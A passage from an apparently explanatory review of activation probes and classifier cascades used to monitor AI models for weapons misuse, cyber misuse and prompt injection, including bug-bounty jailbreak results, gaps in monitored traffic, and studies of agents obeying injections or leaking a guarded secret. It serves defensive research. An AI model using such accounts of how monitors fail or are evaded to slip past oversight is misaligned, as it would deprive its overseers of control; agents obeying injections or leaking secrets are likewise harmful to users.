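|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.02 | 4.01 |

If the answer is harmful, the scores are right because they are low over the harmless opening and high where the harm begins. The plain average still gives a large loss, which would push the probe to raise its scores for the opening. The weighted loss is close to zero because the last position has 99.9% of the weight. If the answer is harmless, the +4 is a false alarm that would stop the answer, and the weighted loss penalises it about four times as heavily as the plain average does. Weighting positions by the absolute value of the score would bring back the original problem,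 because strongly negative scores on a harmless opening would again raise the loss for a harmful answer.

In the team's tests, smoothing and softmax weighting each lowered the share of successful attacks, and using both worked best. The combination also beat two versions of a rule, from the 2025 paper, that uses the highest score so far. The deployed software replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number. The team did not try training with the moving average.

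To test the probe on its own, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not used in training. They set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier and better than a fine-tuned language model about a third of that classifier's size. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a drawback for a monitor meant to distinguish legitimate biology and chemistry from weapons work.

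#### Checking the cost example

The paper's estimate of 377,000 operations per token for a probe on Gemma 3 27B is too low because it uses 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, while the model has 62 layers with 5,376 numbers each. The correct figure is 2 × 62 × 5,376, or about 667,000. That is 77% higher, but still about 12,000 times less than the estimate for Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier.

### The production cascade

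The final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model writes, the probe keeps updating its score. Once the score rises above the escalation threshold, software sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are pre-sigmoid values, so a negative score counts as evidence that the exchange is harmless. Suppose the system refuses any exchange with a final score above zero. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier gives only −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system stops the answer. To clear an exchange that the probe scores as harmful, the classifier's score must be negative and at least about 1.2 times as large as the probe's in absolute value.

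It makes sense to keep the probe's score in the final decision because the two monitors tend to make different mistakes. In the team's tests, combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which probably inflates the results a little. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier, so the benefit doesn't depend on careful tuning.

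Anthropic ran the cascade on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the cascade did not act on its decisions. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole cascade flagged 0.05%, so about 99% of the escalated requests would have gone through.

The 0.05% includes any real attacks that the cascade flagged, so the false positive rate could be lower. The miss rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the traffic contained. In its summary, Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, which is less precise than the paper's description.

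### Four systems compared

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the cascade against three earlier systems, including their own version of the 2025 design. For each system, they paid people to look for universal jailbreaks that worked on eight test questions. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if an attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

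The table gives the computation relative to the 2025 design, and high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. The 95% intervals, which are not from the paper, are calculated from the counts on the assumption that every attempt has the same small, independent chance of success.

| System | Computation | Vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
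| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Production cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

#### Computation

The production cascade uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of this reduction. The cascade of two language models had already reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, partly because of a newer model and more efficient software.

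Replacing the first language model with a probe cut the cascade's compute by another factor of eight. The first language model used a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second model on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, which reduces this to about 0.055.

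Anthropic estimates that the production cascade would add roughly 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model, because the same Haiku classifier would account for a larger share of the total cost.

#### Refusals

Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. However, the team's own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of live requests, and the production cascade refused about a third fewer than that. The cascade also refused more than the two intermediate systems, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%. These rates come from different periods, so changes in what users asked may explain part of the differences. The production cascade's clear benefit is that it uses little compute without a large rise in refusals.

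#### Robustness

The production cascade had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single success. The interval for the rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand and overlaps those of all three other systems. Even if the cascade were no more robust than the 2025 design, a comparison at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. Attempts are also not independent, because one attacker may send thousands of variations on the same idea, so the real uncertainty is greater.

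The test conditions also changed. For the two cascades, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave the attackers the old questions to practise on, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, which counts in favour of the newer systems. The protected Claude model differed between tests too, although Cunningham, Wei and colleagues believe that the classifiers affect robustness more than the model does.

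The results are similar when counting only attacks that answered all eight questions. Participants found four against the 2025 design and none against either cascade. They found one against the exchange classifier, and that attack took 100 hours to develop. But experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, using automated tools and considerable effort. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

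Automated attacks have since become a more demanding test than bug bounties. According to an October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company built an automated attack system and compared it with the bug bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September. Across eight questions and three generations of production classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

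The update does not specify whether the classifiers included probes, or how many of the attacks would count as high-risk vulnerabilities. But it shows that a monitor can be less safe against an automated search for attacks than human attackers' low success rate suggests.

### Traffic that the monitor does not check

A monitor can also fail when all its classifications are correct. In the 2025 bounty programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found similar faults while developing the later systems. They recommend testing the whole service, including the software that carries out the classifier's decision.

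The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but it did not run the classifiers on its contractors' chats until April 2026. A monitor's published error rates apply only to the traffic it checks, so an operator also needs to track which traffic bypasses it.

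### Cyber misuse in later Claude models

The papers on Constitutional Classifiers concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By 2026, Anthropic was also using probes to detect cyber misuse. *Section 3: Cyber* is an outside summary of part of the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary, probes monitored three categories of cyber use on that model, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners.

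Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two products as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same way (Anthropic, 2026). System-side monitors make this arrangement practical because they let the company change which users get which safeguards without retraining the model.

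In Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity. A fine-tuned language model then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account. Recognising a subject should be easier than detecting jailbreak attempts, which the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ had to do. But the Fable 5.1 probe also escalates harmless security questions, so the language model has more to check.

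Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on real violations of its rules, variations of those violations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks from its own automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents, which it considers the main route to large-scale abuse. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers intervened throughout Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 would.

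Legitimate security work can trigger the same switch. Anthropic lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, but blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers are more likely to need it. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5 has. The system card's description of the cascade omits the thresholds, the share of traffic escalated and the added cost, so outsiders cannot compare it with the 2025 production cascade on those points.

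The system card also reports several outside attempts to break the safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions did end with a working exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker model.
- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
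- Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information on 2 of 200 questions. Both were dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve either attack or defence.

These are good results, although Anthropic describes breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult rather than impossible. Any monitor of this kind can also check only what passes through its own service, as the four exploits completed with a second model illustrate.

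Anthropic is less specific about Fable 5's biology classifiers, which it describes as "smaller, automated AI systems". That could mean probes, text classifiers or both. At launch, flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. They now go to the more capable Opus 5, so users lose less when a harmless request is flagged.

### Google and OpenAI

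Kramár and colleagues state that public versions of Gemini now run probes against misuse, including cyberattacks. Their research "directly informed" this deployment, but the statement does not include the probe design, the share of requests flagged or what happens after a flag. The error rates from their experiments, which screened prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, may therefore not apply to the deployed monitor. They caution that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the monitor.

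OpenAI has used a similar cascade, but it may not involve activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which describe a fast classifier that "determines whether or not the content is related to biology". Only content about biology goes on to a check that uses more compute. The fast classifier has the same role as the cyber probe in Fable 5.1, but OpenAI's description fits a small text classifier as well as it fits a probe.

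## Checking what the monitor detects

The cyber probe in Fable 5.1 only has to recognise a subject. Other monitors have to predict what a model will do, such as whether an agent will obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A probe can score well on a test of such predictions by recognising a confound instead, meaning a feature that nearly always accompanies the behaviour in the test data. The confound may be the attack's formatting, a word such as "password", or the mere presence of an instruction. In use, the probe then flags harmless text that has the feature and misses harmful text that lacks it.

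### High scores without reading the text

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined the usual test of probes for prompt injection. The test uses runs in which an agent encounters an injection, and the probe has to distinguish the moments just after the agent reads the injected text from all other moments in the same runs.

Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers that don't describe the text's content. Four measure how far the conversation has progressed, and three measure the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs (the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads). In applications that appeared in the training data, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of activation probes. The injections appear at predictable points and make the tool output longer,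 so position and length are enough to detect them.

To see what the probes had learned, the researchers built two harmless counterparts to each attack. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. At a threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes (medians over six open models). They also flagged 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The probes had learned something about injections, since they ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87, but this is well short of the near-perfect score in the usual test.

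To address this, the researchers added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as negative examples. They also switched to a different linear classifier, which accounts for part of the improvement, so all results in the table use the new classifier and differ only in training data.

| Share flagged at 0.5 | Seen applications, usual data | Seen applications, matched negatives | New applications, usual data | New applications, matched negatives |
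|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

The probe learns to ignore position from the clean twins and formatting from the look-alikes. When the researchers added only the twins, the probe still flagged 89% of the look-alikes. As the last row shows, a threshold of 0.5 misses many more attacks in new applications because the retrained probe's scores are lower there overall, so the operator has to set a new threshold.

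A strict threshold can hide a confound. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs, the original probes flagged only 22% of the look-alikes, which are harmless texts that resemble attacks, and the retrained probes flagged 2%. An operator might therefore notice the problem only when look-alikes become common in its traffic.

Confounds also affect probes on models that read images. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can operate websites from screenshots. The attack was a banner with a malicious instruction, drawn onto the screenshot. The probe separated screens with the banner from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.998, but it separated screens with a gibberish banner from clean screens equally well. When it had to tell malicious banners from gibberish ones, its AUROC was 0.489, about the same as guessing.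 It was somewhat better at telling malicious banners from banners with a harmless instruction (0.718) and almost perfect at telling them from coloured rectangles without text (0.990).

The probe had therefore learned mainly to detect writing on a banner. The test had only 20 runs, and the 95% interval for the comparison with gibberish was 0.327 to 0.647, so the meaning of the writing could still have a moderate effect.

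Li and colleagues also tested injections in page text and tool outputs. Four numbers describing each step separated attacks from clean steps perfectly, while the probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771. This comparison is unfair to the probes because one of the four numbers was the prompt's extra length relative to its clean version, which reveals whether text was inserted. A more informative test compares malicious text with harmless inserted text of roughly the same length. In that test, the probes ranked the harmless text above the malicious text in 70% of runs for page text and 85% for tool outputs.

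### A test procedure

A developer can look for such failures before putting a monitor into use:

1. Define exactly what a positive label means. "The agent has read an injection" and "the agent is about to obey an injection" need different training data and different tests.
2. Hold out whole sources, such as every conversation from one dataset, application or scenario, instead of a random sample from each. Keep all versions of the same task or request on one side of the split.
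3. Compare like cases. Each positive needs negatives from the same scenario and the same point in the conversation, with similar length and formatting.
4. Train a text classifier on the same labels and the same split, and another classifier on facts such as length and position alone. If either one does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the activations add anything.
5. Fix the threshold using separate harmless data. Then report the false positive and false negative rates at that threshold, together with the AUROC.

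Testing on held-out sources cannot reveal a confound that all the sources share, such as the position of an injection, so the second step does not replace the third. It does catch simpler problems, such as test requests that also appear in the training data. Gao found that this was true of 207 of the 969 test requests in the published split of a dataset for predicting refusals. Removing them made little difference to the scores in this case, but a developer has to check to know that.

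The text classifier in the fourth step matters because, as Alain and Bengio observed, activations cannot contain more information than the input. Gao concludes that an ideal text classifier with all the text the model processed would do at least as well as any probe. Real classifiers are not ideal, and a probe can still need fewer examples or less computation. A probe can also have an advantage when the text classifier lacks part of the model's input, such as a hidden system prompt.

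Kale and Vishwanath included such a comparison, using a classifier that counts words and gives rare ones more weight. When trained with matched negatives, it separated attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe did. However, its threshold transferred poorly to new applications. With thresholds set on the training applications, it caught 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the probe caught 82%. With thresholds set on normal traffic from the new application, the word-counting classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%. The better choice therefore depends on whether the operator can collect that traffic first.

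The fifth step is necessary because AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. One of Gao's probes, a secondary design, had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether an agent would carry out an injected task. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. The main design had a lower AUROC, 0.80, but caught two. AUROC can even fall while detection at a low false positive rate improves. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained a refusal probe to do well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals it caught with false positives limited to 10% rose from 78% to 81%. A version for a 5% limit did worse than the original.

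A monitor that passes all five steps may still fail when people try to evade it, and none of the studies described here shows a monitor that withstands determined adversaries.

### Reading an injection and obeying it

A probe can detect that an agent has encountered an attack before the model has done much processing. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that probes on three open models separated injected from clean tool outputs perfectly, starting at the first layer. At such an early layer, the probes were probably responding to the text's wording. But according to *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), an agent that reasons before acting decides whether to follow an injection during that reasoning, not when it reads the injection.

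Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, tested whether probes can distinguish exposure, where the agent has read an injection, from commitment, where it goes on to make the unsafe tool call. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on 280 office tasks from AgentDojo. In 40 tasks there was no injection, in 99 the agent read an injection but its next call was safe, and in 141 it called a tool that the attacker wanted. The probes scored the agent's activations at the two steps before the call.

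Sinha first trained a probe in the usual way, with the 141 unsafe cases as positives and all other cases as negatives. The probe flagged all 141 before the unsafe call. But it also flagged all 99 cases in which the agent ignored the injection, and 18 of the 40 cases with no injection. Software that stopped the agent at every flag would have interrupted these 117 harmless runs.

Sinha then trained new probes only on cases with an injection, so that the presence of an attack could not help them. The table gives AUROCs for three models. The "exposure" column measures how well the probe separates clean cases from attacked cases in which the agent stayed safe. The other columns measure how well the classifier predicts which attacked agents will make the unsafe call, and the last two of these test it on user tasks absent from the training data.

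| Model | Exposure, usual training | Commitment, usual training | Commitment, retrained probe | Commitment, text classifier | Retrained probe, new tasks | Text classifier, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

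The usual training produced different kinds of probe for different models. On Qwen, the probe detected exposure but predicted commitment only weakly. On Mistral, it predicted commitment fairly well but ranked clean cases above attacked-but-safe ones. Of the 353 negatives for Mistral, 313 were attacked-but-safe, so training pushed the scores of such cases down. A developer couldn't tell from the overall AUROC alone which kind of probe they had.

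Sinha attributes the better prediction of commitment mainly to the choice of training cases, but the table overstates that effect because the probes it compares also differ in type. The usual training used a centroid probe, which compares an activation with the average of each class, while the retrained probe is logistic. When Sinha retrained the centroid probe on Qwen, its AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.763. That is about half the gain in the table, and the 95% intervals for the two figures overlap.

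The text classifier, which counts words and word pairs, predicted commitment about as well as the probe on Qwen and OLMo. On Mistral the classifier did better, except on new tasks, where the probe did. There is less evidence from other kinds of attack. On four unfamiliar attack templates, the logistic probe's AUROC fell to 0.572, while the centroid probe had 0.756 and the text classifier 0.794. On travel tasks, the centroid probe had the highest AUROC, 0.837. These tests contained only 33 and 15 unsafe calls, too few to show which kind of monitor transfers best.

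Qwen's estimates of how likely it was to comply predicted its unsafe calls with an AUROC of only 0.615, even though its ratings of whether an injection was present were nearly perfect. A language model used as a judge would therefore also look excellent in a test that compares only attacked and clean cases.

A monitor that detects exposure to injections can still be a good first stage in a cascade, since an operator may want a closer look at every injection. But the operator should not treat its flags as predictions that the agent will misbehave.

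### Predicting which call will leak a secret

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Leonidas Raghav compared probes and text monitors under tighter controls. One agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token for releasing software, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret over up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses for a while and then gives in. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the input to each call, before the agent writes anything, and has to identify the call in which the agent leaks the secret.

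Every scored call comes from an agent under this pressure, so the presence of a request cannot help the probe distinguish leaking calls from others. Timing could still help it, because leaks tend to come in early rounds. Raghav therefore compared each leaking call only with other calls from the same scenario and round.

Suppose, for example, that eight of ten calls in round 2 are leaks, and two of ten calls in round 12 are. A detector that looks only at the round number and rates round 2 as riskier has an AUROC of 0.80 over all 20 calls. Within each round, it gives every call the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

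Raghav tested on each of the study's six scenarios in turn, after training on the other five. The table gives the AUROC within scenario and round for the probe, for a text classifier trained on the same calls (the better of two versions), and for Jev, a commercial language model that Raghav did not train on the task.

| Monitor | Qwen3-32B, held-out scenarios | Qwen3-32B, later episodes | gpt-oss-20b, held-out scenarios |
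|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained text classifier | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Jev | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

In the later episodes, the probe caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls, while Jev alone caught 10 at about the same false-alarm rate. The text classifier, which only counts words, was nearly as good as the probe, so most of the probe's advantage over Jev came from training on labelled examples. The probe led the text classifier by about 0.04 in held-out scenarios and had no clear lead in the later episodes. Those episodes reuse scenarios from the training data, so they are a weaker test of generalisation, despite their higher scores.

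The probe gave little warning of leaks. On Qwen3-32B, its AUROC was 0.96 for the leaking call, but fell to 0.75 for predicting a leak one call ahead and 0.67 for predicting one in the current or next round. For predicting whether the agent would ever leak, it was 0.53, close to chance. Combining these results into one figure would obscure that the useful signal appears only just before the leak.

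Raghav also checked whether the probe detected a broken rule or just an imminent disclosure. He replayed calls that leaked the secret, with the instruction changed to permit sharing, and the median score did not change. The conversations still contained the agent's earlier refusals, which may have kept the scores high. But in new episodes, when the agent shared the secret right after reading it, at least 97% of disclosures crossed the threshold, whether or not the operator allowed them. Otherwise, 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones crossed it. The software around this probe would need another way to determine which disclosures are allowed.

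All six of the study's scenarios follow one template, and each secret is a fixed string that a simple text filter could find in the output. A probe would be more useful against reworded or encoded leaks, which the study did not test.

### Does the original computation matter?

If a word-counting classifier performs nearly as well as a probe, the activations may contain little that is specific to the moment when the model acted. James Oldfield and colleagues tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* by comparing activations from the model's original run, which produced the behaviour, with activations from the same model processing a slightly changed version of the conversation afterwards.

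In the main task, a model reads an anecdote and judges whether the writer was in the wrong. The prompt also hints at the answer the user prefers. The researchers ran each prompt with and without the hint, and kept the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer with the hint present. The monitor has to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. This suits a study of activations because the answer matches the hint in every case, so the answer alone can't show whether the hint changed it.

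The monitor was a set of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model's weights, and it was more powerful than a linear probe. The researchers switched the adapters on only after the conversation had ended, so they could use the model's stored computation without affecting its answer. In a preliminary test, the researchers added a vector to the activations with either a positive or a negative sign, and the monitor learned to distinguish the two. This confirmed that such a monitor can detect information found only in the activations.

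For the main comparison, they trained separate monitors on the original run and on three changed versions: one with reworded text, one with the same text packed into a single message, and one with the conversation intact but a system prompt added. Every monitor predicted what happened in the original run. The table gives their AUROCs. The "answer margin" is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run.

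| Source of the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reworded text | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Model asked without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

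The original run gave the best predictions on every model, but its lead over the best changed version was at most 0.014. It also did better in a second task, in which an injection told a coding agent to accept a change to a program. Because the lead is small, an operator who kept only the text of a conversation could probably run it through the model again later and lose little accuracy.

All the predictors did worse on anecdotes where rewording the text changed whether the hint had altered the model's answer. The answer margin did especially badly, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The monitor on the original run was still the best on average, often with a larger lead than in the full test set. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the original computation can matter.

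The experiment does not show that a separate text classifier would do as well, because all the changed versions still use activations from the monitored model. It also covers only one-word answers without reasoning. A replay of a long agent task might differ more from the original run.

### When a language model is the better classifier

Josh Engels, a Google DeepMind researcher and coauthor of the Gemini study, wrote in a personal capacity that he thinks a language model is usually a better classifier than a probe. Several results fit his view, including one in which a prompted Llama-3.3-70B detected high-stakes conversations better than a probe on the same model's activations. Engels lists four situations in which he thinks a probe can be better.

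The clearest advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra compute, provided that the monitored model computes the activations anyway. A word-counting classifier also needs very little compute, so saving compute is a stronger reason to choose a probe over a language model than over text classifiers in general.

A probe may also help when the model's output is untrustworthy, as when it deceives its user or behaves differently because it recognises a test. Confounds are a particular danger here. Kale and Vishwanath cite a deception probe that flagged conversations about deception even when the model's answer was honest. A developer relying on a deception probe therefore needs to include honest conversations about deception among the negative examples.

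In Engels's third case, the model has the necessary knowledge, but the prompt doesn't draw it out. The probe then learns what to detect from the labelled examples. The poor results of Jev, and of Qwen when it predicted its own actions, fit this case. But the trained text classifiers did almost as well as the probes in both studies, so the results are stronger evidence for training on examples than for using activations.

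The last case is calibration, which is how well a stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. A model's activations may contain useful information about its uncertainty even when its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, and a probe can sometimes extract that information more accurately.

Engels's advice applies most directly when a developer has to choose one classifier. A system can also combine a probe with a text classifier. Cunningham et al. and McKenzie et al. got better results that way, apparently because the two tend to make different errors. Gao also found a benefit with thresholds fixed in advance. On a set of high-stakes requests with a 5% limit on false alarms, a word-based classifier caught 38% of the positives, a probe caught 50%, and the two together caught 64%.

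Combining a probe with a text monitor does not always help. When Gao combined the two to predict refusals, the pair caught 72% under the same limit, the same as the probe alone. Raghav stopped an agent only when the probe and a text monitor both flagged a call. With the rate of wrongly stopped episodes held at about one in twenty, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes and the probe alone caught 10. Requiring agreement discards every leak that either monitor misses, so averaging the scores might have worked better. A developer should therefore test the exact combination rule the system will use, and compare the pair with two text classifiers as well as with each monitor alone.

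## Showing the model its own probe reading

The ways of using a probe's reading differ in how much of the decision they leave to the model. Suppose an agent has just read an email, and a probe gives a score of 0.8 for an injected instruction. The table shows five ways to use that score, starting with the one that leaves the model the least choice.

| Design | Use of the score of 0.8 | What remains up to the model |
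|---|---|---|
| Enforced verdict | Software blocks the next tool call | Nothing about that call |
| Inserted text | Software adds a warning to the context or writes the start of the reply | Whether to go along with the text |
| Visible score | Software writes "injection probe: 0.8" into the context | What the number means and whether to act on it |
| Callable probe | Software returns the score if the model asks for it | Whether to ask, when, and what to do next |
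| Trained self-report | None, because the model states the quantity without a probe | The reading itself, as well as the response |

The first design covers the blocks and escalations described earlier. Most of the published experiments test the second.

### Suggesting whether to use a tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes Probe&Prefill, a system that writes the first sentence of the model's reply. The researchers built tasks in arithmetic, factual recall and tracing step-by-step procedures. An easy factual task is to name the capital of France, while a hard one is to answer a question about an invented entity that only the tool has information on. They had each model answer the training tasks without tools and labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They then fitted a linear probe to 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. On six Qwen3 and Llama models,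 it predicted the need for a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

Without the probe, the models called tools far too often. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools are expensive reduced the calls, including ones they needed to make. The table shows changes from a neutral prompt, averaged over the six models. Probe&Prefill uses a threshold of 0.5, and accuracy is in percentage points.

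| Difficulty | Calls per task, "expensive" prompt | Accuracy, "expensive" prompt | Calls per task, Probe&Prefill | Accuracy, Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.55 | −6.3 | −0.66 | −1.1 |
| Medium | −0.47 | −7.9 | −0.54 | −3.4 |
| Hard | −0.35 | −11.1 | −0.24 | −0.8 |
| All | −0.46 | −8.4 | −0.48 | −1.7 |

The two methods saved about the same number of calls, but the prompt reduced accuracy five times as much. Probe&Prefill saved the most calls on easy tasks, where the model could usually do without the tool, and the fewest on hard ones.

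The project page for *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* gives the overall saving as 48% of tool calls, while the paper gives 38%. The paper's figure is probably right. Its table shows a saving of 0.48 calls per task, and the models originally made between about 0.9 and 2 calls per task. 0.48 is 38% of 1.26 calls, which is within that range. The page also gives 6% for the best prompt with a similar accuracy loss, where the table has 0.06 calls per task, so the page seems to present calls per task as percentages in both places.

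In a separate test on questions that require web searches, the method cut search calls by 20% to 56%, and the paper reports no loss of accuracy.

#### When the model ignores the suggestion

The researchers call the inserted sentence a "soft" prefill because the model can override it. The Qwen models mostly followed it, but the Llama models partly ignored it, which the researchers attribute to weak instruction following. They therefore also tried a "hard" prefill, in which the software writes the opening characters of either a final answer or a tool call, so the model can only complete the format the probe has chosen. This restored control over how many tool calls the Llama models made.

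A hard prefill works by inserting text, but it still enforces the probe's verdict. If the probe wrongly predicts that a hard task needs no tool, the model has to guess. The soft version lets the model correct such mistakes, but this improves the result only if the model is right more often than the probe when they disagree. In the paper, the probe was more accurate than the models' own stated judgements about whether they needed a tool, so overrides probably did little good.

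### Prompting an agent to think about an injection

Software can also insert text only when the probe flags a case. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, call their version AGRI (Action-Guiding Reasoning Intervention). A linear probe reads the activation just before the agent starts writing each turn. If the score is above 0.5, software begins the agent's reasoning with a short passage about the danger of injected instructions, and does the same for the next three turns. The agent then finishes the reasoning and chooses its action.

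This design responds to two common problems that the researchers found when they examined 634 turns in which the probe had detected an injection. In some turns, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the risk. In others, the agent mentioned the risk but didn't account for it in its next action. The inserted passage is meant to bring the risk into the reasoning and connect it to the next action.

The probe only detects whether the latest tool output contains an injection, which Sinha distinguishes from predicting whether the agent will obey it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models, in tests where the attack, task type and agent instructions were all absent from the training data. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers picked each model's best layer using the same test data.

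They tested AGRI on six models with some of the most effective attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Each combination of model and defence went through 3,408 attack attempts and 291 runs of harmless tasks. Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of harmless tasks the agent completed. The "reminder" attaches a safety warning to every tool output and "always on" uses AGRI's passage at every turn, so neither needs a probe.

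| Model | No defence | Reminder | AGRI, always on | AGRI with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% / 50.7% | 8.5% / 47.9% | 2.3% / 29.2% | 3.2% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
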